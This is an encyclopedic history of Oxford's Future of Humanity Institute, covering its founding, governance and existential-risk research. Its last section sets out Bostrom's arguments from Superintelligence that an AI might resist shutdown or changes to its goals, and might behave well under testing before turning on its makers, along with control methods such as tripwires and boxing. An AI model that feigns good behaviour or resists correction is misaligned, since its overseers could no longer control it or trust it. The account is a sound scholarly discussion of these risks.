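# The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

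## What the institute was and how it sat within Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could cut them short. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran until 16 April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although many of its researchers came from computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields. At its largest, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff.

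The institute's central subject was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The wider term, global catastrophic risk, covers any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. From about 2011, a growing share of the institute's work concerned artificial intelligence. This work covered AI safety, research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, and later AI governance, the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people develop and use AI. In the statement that replaced its website in 2024, the institute also listed the ethics of human enhancement, forecasting, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and anthropics, the study of how the fact that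 we exist to observe the world should affect our reasoning about it.

Effective altruism and longtermism both developed partly inside the institute. Effective altruism is a research field and movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Existential risk connects the two because, if the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even slightly reducing the chance of extinction may do more good than most other things a person could fund or work on.

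| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the institute |
| 2008 | FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risk, and a book of essays on the subject appears |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, backs a grant of up to £13.3 million |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
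| 2024 | The institute closes |

The fullest inside account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. The journalist Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) draws on interviews with Bostrom and many former staff. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, and the faculty has published no account of its own, so we have only the institute's side on most points about daily life and motives.

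### The founding

Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at the University of Gothenburg, then took postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve human biology, above all by extending life. By 2001 Bostrom was writing about existential risks, including nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and by 2003 he held a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty. A good part of the programme therefore existed before the institute did. Three of the key papers that FHI listed when it closed predate the institute, and Bostrom wrote all three alone.

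The money came from James Martin, a British-born computing entrepreneur who had read physics at Oxford in the 1950s and had foreseen much of the internet age in his book *The Wired Society*. Martin told Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, that he thought university researchers had become too specialised to deal with humanity's largest problems. In June 2005 he gave the university an endowment to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later renamed the Oxford Martin School.

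Accounts of the size of the gift differ, probably because the exchange rate changed. Ough puts it at more than £70 million and calls it the largest in Oxford's history up to then, while The Independent's headline was *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*. The Oxford Martin School records an endowment of $100 million, which was worth about £60 million in 2005. When edie, an environmental news site, converted the same sum in 2009, after the pound had fallen, it came to £71 million.

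Bostrom's institute received only a small part of this money. The Independent reported that the endowment would yield about £3 million a year for research. By Sandberg's figures, FHI's first grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The initial award paid for a few people for three years.

Bostrom won that share after Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. Former staff also tell a story, which Ough reports as institute lore, that the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner for donors and Martin came away captivated. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom cannot remember which dinner took place when. He says there was no single turning point.

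The Future of Humanity Institute announced on its first web page that it would become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". The page listed four programmes: global catastrophic risks, ways of maximising human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. Two of the four were about improving human beings. Artificial intelligence came up once, in a question that paired it with molecular manufacturing.

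Bostrom hired three researchers. One was Sandberg, a fellow Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Sandberg was interviewed in July 2005 at the philosophy faculty, where he explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff judging his application. He started work in January 2006.

### University, division, faculty, college and School

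Oxford is a federation, and FHI was part of the university itself rather than any college. The university is a single legal corporation, formally "The Chancellor, Masters and Scholars". The colleges are separate legal bodies with their own statutes, endowments and governing fellows. They choose undergraduates and teach them in tutorials, while the university sets the syllabus, examines students and awards degrees, according to the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure*.

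FHI was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy, which is part of the Humanities Division, one of Oxford's four divisions of departments and faculties. Each faculty covers a subject, and its board reports to the board of its division. The university's Council decides overall strategy, but according to the University of Oxford's *Governance and finance*, it leaves day-to-day decisions on matters such as finance and planning to the divisions.

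This position settled most practical questions. Oxford's researchers have their contracts with the university itself, and a department administers them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar* job description lists the division as Humanities, the department as the Faculty of Philosophy, and the institute under "Location". Pay followed the university's scales, so Bostrom could not simply offer more to someone he badly wanted. The institute's *Vacancy* notice for a postdoctoral fellow offered a Grade 7 salary, between £28,839 and £38,757 at October 2008 rates, for a fixed term of two years. Bostrom told Ough that a Yale Law School graduate had worked for FHI as a low-level administrator for very little money because the salary rules allowed no more.

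A central University of Oxford team checks grant applications against the university's standards of quality and risk, approves them and manages the resulting offers. The money then goes to an account in the department. Sandberg describes a small grant that needed a long correspondence to reach FHI's account within the faculty, even after the funder and the university had both approved it. The director could not approve appointments alone either. Selection panels included faculty members from outside the institute, which by Sandberg's account narrowed the choice to candidates whose work other academics could recognise. He writes that senior people whose home discipline lay outside philosophy were nearly impossible to hire.

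FHI owed its existence to the Martin School but answered to the Faculty of Philosophy. On its first web page, FHI described itself as set up "as part of" the School, which was never a department. A press officer told Guinnessy in 2005 that the School was "a virtual school in a way", without a real physical base. In *The Oxford Martin School*, Adlen (2019), writing as the School's research manager, calls it an "intramural funder" that pays for programmes that researchers elsewhere in the university propose and run. Under the current rules in the School's *Opportunities for research funding*, applicants must already hold university contracts, and they apply as members of departments. Those rules are much later than 2005, but FHI's arrangement fitted the same pattern. Its vacancy notice described it as part of the School and "hosted by" the Faculty of Philosophy.

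Philosophy was the natural host because Bostrom already worked there. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, was a nearby ally, and Sandberg writes that FHI developed inside and alongside it in its early years.

Membership of the School brought FHI more than money. Martin spoke up for the institute on his visits to Oxford, and the School's director, Ian Goldin, pressed researchers to show how their findings could make a practical difference, which suited FHI well. The tie later loosened. The Oxford Martin School's page *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, but the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015 as the end of its funding. Sandberg's figures explain much of the difference, since they show a second School programme, on the impacts of future technology, which began as the first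 grant was running out. After that programme ended too, FHI no longer had funding from the School, its first patron, and its posts remained under the control of the faculty, as they always had been.

### How the institute worked

Bostrom wanted to give unusual people time to think, free from the ordinary duties of academic life. He compared his researchers to jewels and told Ough that he wanted to build an "organisational fixture" around them to minimise distractions. They did not have to teach. They were to choose questions by their importance and by whether analysis could make progress on them, with little regard for a subject's standing within a discipline. Bostrom called this an "opportunistic research agenda" in his April 2006 progress report, which Sandberg quotes.

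The institute was slower to gain freedom from publishing in the usual journals. Money was short in the early years, and staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, sometimes on topics that mattered less to them, because those topics had funding. This very small group produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. The pressure eased later, as donors appeared who attached fewer conditions.

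The institute had little formal organisation. Sandberg recalls very few planning meetings; people met to discuss ideas or present research, often without arranging it beforehand. Bostrom arrived in the afternoon and worked into the night, and colleagues seldom knocked on his door.

The senior researchers had very different temperaments and methods. Sandberg worked on the widest range of subjects and was particularly interested in whole brain emulation, the idea of reproducing a human mind on a computer. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, helped found effective altruism and tried to quantify moral questions. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, approached the future as a design problem, starting from what physics would allow someone to build. Stuart Armstrong joined in 2011 as a technical researcher on AI safety. Sandberg, Ord and Drexler stayed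 until the institute closed.

Most people did not stay that long. FHI gave new researchers fixed-term contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that "maybe about 30%" received an extension. He defends the practice, arguing that dismissing anyone at Oxford is nearly impossible, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on someone who might not work out. He also thinks they put off careerists, but does not consider that they may equally have put off good candidates who needed a secure income. Oxford accepts the end of a project, or of its outside funding, as grounds for letting a fixed-term post lapse. Because FHI was staffed this way, it depended on someone's continued willingness to renew contracts, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew them.

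For most of its existence FHI occupied part of Littlegate House, an office building on St Ebbe's Street that it shared with the Uehiro Centre. Around 2011 it moved downstairs to larger rooms, where whiteboards ran most of the way round a central space named after Martin. Much of the institute's thinking happened in conversation in front of them. Two other rooms commemorated Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers credited with averting nuclear war in 1983 and 1962. By October 2019 staff were fitting desks into every available corner to hold the 40 or so employees and a changing population of interns, summer fellows and visitors. In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, on the edge of the city, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. By June 2022, with hiring frozen, the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

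Ough's claim that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it is doubtful by headcount, since the faculty had more than 50 philosophers in permanent posts alone. But FHI had certainly outgrown the habits of a group of four. Sandberg concedes that an informal structure cannot survive beyond a certain size, and that FHI needed to replace its own gradually but "somewhat failed" to do so. He also regrets how little effort he and his colleagues put into university politics and into their relations with the faculty's philosophers.

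## The research on existential risk, 2005–2019

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre worked on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve memory, attention or reasoning. According to Sandberg, the staff produced what the grant required, but it also gave them a protected space to work on questions they cared about more.

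Those questions gradually settled into three groups: technologies that could change the human condition, risks that could end or cripple civilisation, and methods for thinking about such things when there is almost no data. By 2010 the staff had published widely on human enhancement, but they had come to think it would matter much less over the next few years than global catastrophes or artificial intelligence, so it stopped being one of the institute's main subjects. The interest in method lasted and led to the institute's most solid work on existential risk.

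### From enhancement to catastrophe

FHI did some of its early work on method in public, on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the study of the future that it started in November 2006. The blog later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, also grew out of it.

Whole brain emulation, Sandberg's particular interest, was the subject of a workshop in 2007. The next year, he and Bostrom published a long report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, on the technical advances that emulation would require. The report is listed in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* among the technical reports, a series for work that the institute thought too short, too technical or too far from the mainstream for a journal. The field has stayed small. Many of the original participants met again in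 Oxford in 2023, and Sandberg writes that much of what they imagined in 2007 is now practical reality, though as a co-author of the roadmap he is hardly neutral.

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an edited book whose subjects, as Ough lists them, included asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Specialists had studied several of these dangers separately for decades. The book and a conference the same year treated them as instances of one problem. AI was only one of several topics at the conference, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI. Sandberg calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community, and adds that people outside the institute did much of the field-building. Peter Taylor, a research associate at the institute, set up the Lighthill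 Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge of catastrophic risks to insurers.

Another speaker, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, discussed the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator about to start up near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Three of the institute's researchers were then working out why people should not take such a figure at face value.

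### Why a tiny probability can mislead

Suppose a careful report concludes that some experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that this figure is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Reports contain mistakes, and the chance of a mistake may be far greater than one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

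P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the number in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. In the authors' example both of these are one in a thousand. The sum is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Put Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ in place of the one in a billion and the total hardly changes. Once an estimate is much smaller than the chance of error, making it smaller still tells us nothing.

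One in a thousand is not a harsh guess at how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the biomedical literature which suggests that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. To make the chance of error easier to judge, the authors divide it among three places where an argument can fail:

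- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

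The probability that the whole argument is sound is roughly the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct.

A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk that it would produce planet-destroying "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the estimated risk.

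The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the observation that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon and stars are still there. In 2005, when the collider had already run for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that if such collisions did destroy planets, the only surviving observers would be on planets that had escaped by chance. When they corrected the argument for this, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion that the collider was safe still held. The example supports the point Ord and colleagues made about how often experts miss things, but it also shows that a flawed safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is much danger.

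"Probing the Improbable" calculated how reliable the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider needed to be. With about 6.5 billion people alive, if society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability that the safety argument was flawed and disaster followed, P(X|not A)P(not A), had to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of similar quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and the paper found no basis for such confidence. It concluded that the existing safety report should not be the last word, though it did not claim that the collider was dangerous. It praised the report's main analysis, which Mangano co-wrote, for giving several independent reasons for safety, since they were less likely to all be wrong at once. The physicists argued that black holes would evaporate;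 that if they did not, they would be unlikely to behave in the one way that made colliders riskier than cosmic rays; and that if they did behave that way, they would already have destroyed dense stars in large numbers.

The paper answers several objections. One is that extra uncertainty is as likely to lower a risk estimate as to raise it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. The paper's reply is that, with no mechanism linking pencils to doomsday, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. The paper could also contain errors of its own. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is wrong and that readers should trust reports as written, the remaining 10 per cent would still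 raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The weak point, as the authors admit, is P(X|not A), because nobody knows how likely a black hole is to destroy the Earth if the physicists have made a mistake. If the worked example had used one in a million for this probability instead of one in a thousand, the final answer would have been about two in a billion, close to the original figure. The formula identifies the probability that a decision depends on, but someone still has to estimate it.

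### How survival limits the natural risk

A larger question than the risk from colliders was whether nature or humanity poses the greater threat. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) set an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. They based it on *Homo sapiens* having survived for at least 200,000 years, a record that reflects every natural hazard, known or not. Adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on would miss any hazard that nobody has discovered.

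Their basic model assumes a constant yearly risk of extinction, so the chance of surviving for a given time is exp(−rate × years). At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance that humanity would have survived its 200,000 years so far is exp(−20), or about two in a billion. At roughly 1 in 14,000 per year it is one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it is one in ten. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting humanity's survival from an earlier date gives tighter limits.

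| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest of these ceilings, 1 in 14,000 per year, amounts to only about 0.7 per cent per century.

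But humanity's long survival might reflect luck rather than safety, because we could hardly have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom had found the same problem in the collider argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address it by adding a step they call "observerhood", which a species must reach before it can measure its own record. The step might be language, writing or science. They then test how well different extinction rates fit a 200,000-year record of survival, counting only the cases in which humans reach that step before dying out.

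If species become observers by chance at a constant rate, the limits barely change. Even if becoming observers would normally take billions of years, the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 per year rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 less than doubles. This is because high extinction rates leave no time for species to become observers late. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that became observers would have done so unusually early, and they would look back on a record of about 1,000 years rather than the 200,000 years humans have survived.

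The defence against observer selection bias fails if humans needed a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to become observers, because every observer would then see a long record of survival, however dangerous the world was. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" treats this as implausible because cultural development was so uneven. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, but the paper also includes checks that depend much less on our having survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well under the paper's upper bound for humans, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or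 about one every 30 million.

The limits on natural risk apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. A disease that would once have killed a single isolated population can now travel by aeroplane, and humanity has no 200,000-year record of surviving nuclear weapons. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" still concludes that human-made risks are probably greater, but acknowledges that this part is more speculative. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000, and more than 250 times the limit of 1 in 870,000. This comparison depends on the assumed one in a thousand. The limits on natural risk are much firmer than the claim about human-made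 risk that people often draw from them.

### Astronomical waste

FHI's argument for why extinction should matter more than other disasters came from a paper older than the institute, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom began with the resources that go unused while humanity stays on one planet. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If future people were minds running on computers built around those stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

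Bostrom argues that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed in developing technology, even though his argument about delay seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might bring space settlement forward or push it back by years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, but Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

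The argument depends on several premises. Settling the stars must be possible. Future lives must be worth living, and creating them must count as a benefit. Their value must add up, so that a trillion good lives are worth far more than a billion, and must not shrink too much merely because the lives come later. We must also be willing to act on small changes in the probability of enormous outcomes.

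Bostrom considers how the argument changes without the premise about creating lives. A "person-affecting" view gives weight only to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. On this view, sudden extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, which would be terrible but comparable in scale with poverty and disease. Bostrom then argues that these people might have at least a 1 per cent chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement. Person-affecting utilitarians who accept this would care a great deal about extinction, but they would also want technology to arrive soon enough to save existing people from old age. The claim that safety always comes first therefore depends on a contested view about the value of people who do not yet exist.

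The calculation also assumes that no other civilization has already settled the stars. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that, given how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence, an almost empty universe is quite likely, so the absence of visible aliens needs no special explanation.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

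Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

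Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, a few angry or deluded people could have destroyed cities at will. Bostrom also describes dangers that do not require malice. A weapon might give such an advantage to whoever strikes first that ordinary governments feel forced to use it. Millions of people might each do something slightly harmful, such as emitting greenhouse gases in a world where the climate was far more sensitive to them. An experiment might also have a hidden flaw, a (possible) danger for which Bostrom cites Ord and colleagues.

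Two related ideas came from the institute's wider research. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the recipe for an easily made bomb. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it tends to happen because the person who most overestimates its benefits goes ahead.

Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and for some inventions constant worldwide surveillance. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true, and says the paper does not settle any policy by itself. Responding to the idea before the journal published it, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against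 relying too heavily on governance. The evidence does little to settle the question, because a long record of survival limits how large a constant risk could be but provides almost no information about an invention nobody has made yet.

### The objections of Cremer and Kemp

The most thorough criticism of this research was *Democratising Risk*, a paper on the whole field published in December 2021 by Carla Zoe Cremer, then affiliated with FHI, and Luke Kemp, then affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field, and traced it largely to Bostrom. As they describe it, the approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being.

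Their objection about values begins with the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's version counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. They suspect few people would agree, and cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also object to more neutral definitions, such as Ord's in *The Precipice*, because "humanity's potential" still has to be defined, and the author's values can influence that definition unnoticed.

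Cremer and Kemp also object to dividing risk into separate hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI, and asking whether each could kill everyone. Researchers on disasters and climate look at exposure, vulnerability and people's responses as well as the hazard itself. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme may not look like a global catastrophic risk on its own, but if a war or solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise quickly, and the two disasters together could be catastrophic. A list of separate hazards leaves out such combinations. It also favours speculative dangers, because it is hard to rule out a story about something that does not exist yet.

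It also draws attention away from the political and economic systems that produce the hazards. Cremer and Kemp accuse the field of treating dangerous technology as more or less inevitable, so that people can only develop protective technology first. They cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curbed research on it, as evidence that countries can hold a technology back. After FHI closed, they republished their case as a chapter in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

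In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the paper, Cremer (2021) wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several people involved in funding replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. One reader thought the paper tried to cover too much, made claims without arguing for them, and ignored both the existing case for developing safer technologies first and the difficulty of giving future generations a voice in democratic decisions. Another replied that people can want to stop particular technologies without opposing progress.

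The objection about values applies to some of FHI's results more than others. The limit on natural extinction is a calculation about survival and does not depend on how one values future people. Ord and colleagues base their calculations of collider risk on 6.5 billion deaths and deliberately leave out future generations. The objection applies much more to *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued there that one need not be a utilitarian to accept the argument, since friendship, character or beauty could also make future lives valuable, provided that the value adds up across people. Cremer and Kemp grant that many moral views condemn extinction but deny that many of them make the distant future an overwhelming priority, and Bostrom's paper does not refute them on that narrower point.

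They doubt that anyone can check subjective estimates of existential risk, and fear that expressing them as numbers makes them seem more scientific than they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about AI and was not written in reply to them, argues that risk management often has to use rough, disputed expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This partly answers their objection, since it gives a reason to use such estimates, though not to trust them very far.

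The charge of neglecting systems only partly applies to FHI. From 2013 to 2016 the institute studied how insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models might create a shared weakness, and most of the dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* arise from incentives and weak institutions. But Bostrom quickly dismisses halting technological development altogether, because he considers it unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The second reason relies on the definition that Cremer and Kemp dispute. Without it, he could still argue that a general halt would be very harmful and almost impossible to enforce, but not that it would be as bad as extinction.

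## The book Superintelligence and the turn to AI safety

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. By Sandberg's account, the dangers of machines that could improve themselves were a much larger subject than Bostrom had expected, and the chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it took over the project. Oxford University Press published the resulting book in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

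### From a chapter to a book

FHI had an internal study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The group discussed Bostrom's drafts and wrote its own papers. FHI also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

FHI held its first conference explicitly devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. An early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. FHI held a second conference in December 2012, alongside an academic meeting on AGI that Oxford hosted. In September 2013, FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Sandberg gives much of the credit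 for these events to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined through the Martin School's programme on future technology.

Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's researchers responded by submitting papers to AI conferences, where those people would referee them.

### The argument of the book

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest. He describes several routes to one. Programmers might write it, or researchers might copy a human brain into software. People might also improve biological brains, connect brains to computers, or organise themselves into much more capable networks. If one route failed, another might still succeed. Bostrom expects software to reach the highest levels of intelligence, since it can be copied and run on faster hardware.

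The next step concerns speed. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does much of this work itself, every gain in its ability increases the effort available for the next gain. Unless recalcitrance rises just as fast, progress accelerates. Bostrom thought the move from roughly human ability to superintelligence would probably be quick, perhaps quick enough for one project to gain a lead that nobody else could challenge.

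Such a machine's behaviour would depend on its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already set out the two claims on which this part of the book rests. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and someone can have plenty of that skill and still want something absurd. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man could be an excellent planner even though we might call him irrational.

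The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent usually has a better chance of achieving a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, because it would then no longer work towards the old ones. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are also useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that deliberately changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

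Together the two theses imply that a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm without malice. If its goal leaves out something people care about, it may use up what they need and resist their attempts to stop it. Bostrom calls preventing this the control problem, and divides possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world or installing tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that make such limits unnecessary.

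Bostrom argued that a machine that understood its position might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. A goal written down in advance could also go wrong in ways its author never considered. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into grins. Since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent later corrections, Bostrom concluded that people had to solve the control problem before building one.

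### The premises that critics reject

Some early reviewers doubted that the subject was urgent. They pointed out that researchers had been predicting since the 1960s that machines would overtake people, and that even the best machines of 2014 were intelligent only in a narrow sense. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems do a wide range of skilled intellectual work.

The dispute over speed is more serious. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for years that improvements would come from many places and spread between them, so no single project would suddenly overtake the world. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend), also expected a slower change. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he guessed that AI would take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity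 to making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month. Christiano still considered a few years alarmingly short, but it would leave people some time to notice failures and respond. Progress so far fits this view better than a sudden leap by one project, because several competing companies have released a long series of gradually stronger models. We do not yet know whether that pattern would continue once AI did most AI research.

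Philosophers have concentrated on the orthogonality thesis. One objection is that if moral truths exist, and if anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a superintelligent machine might become good by understanding enough. Bostrom replies that a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truth. Critics find this reply too convenient because it protects the thesis by excluding moral understanding from the definition of intelligence. They also doubt that intelligence and desire are as separable in practice as the thesis implies, since a drug addict who became far more intelligent might lose the craving.

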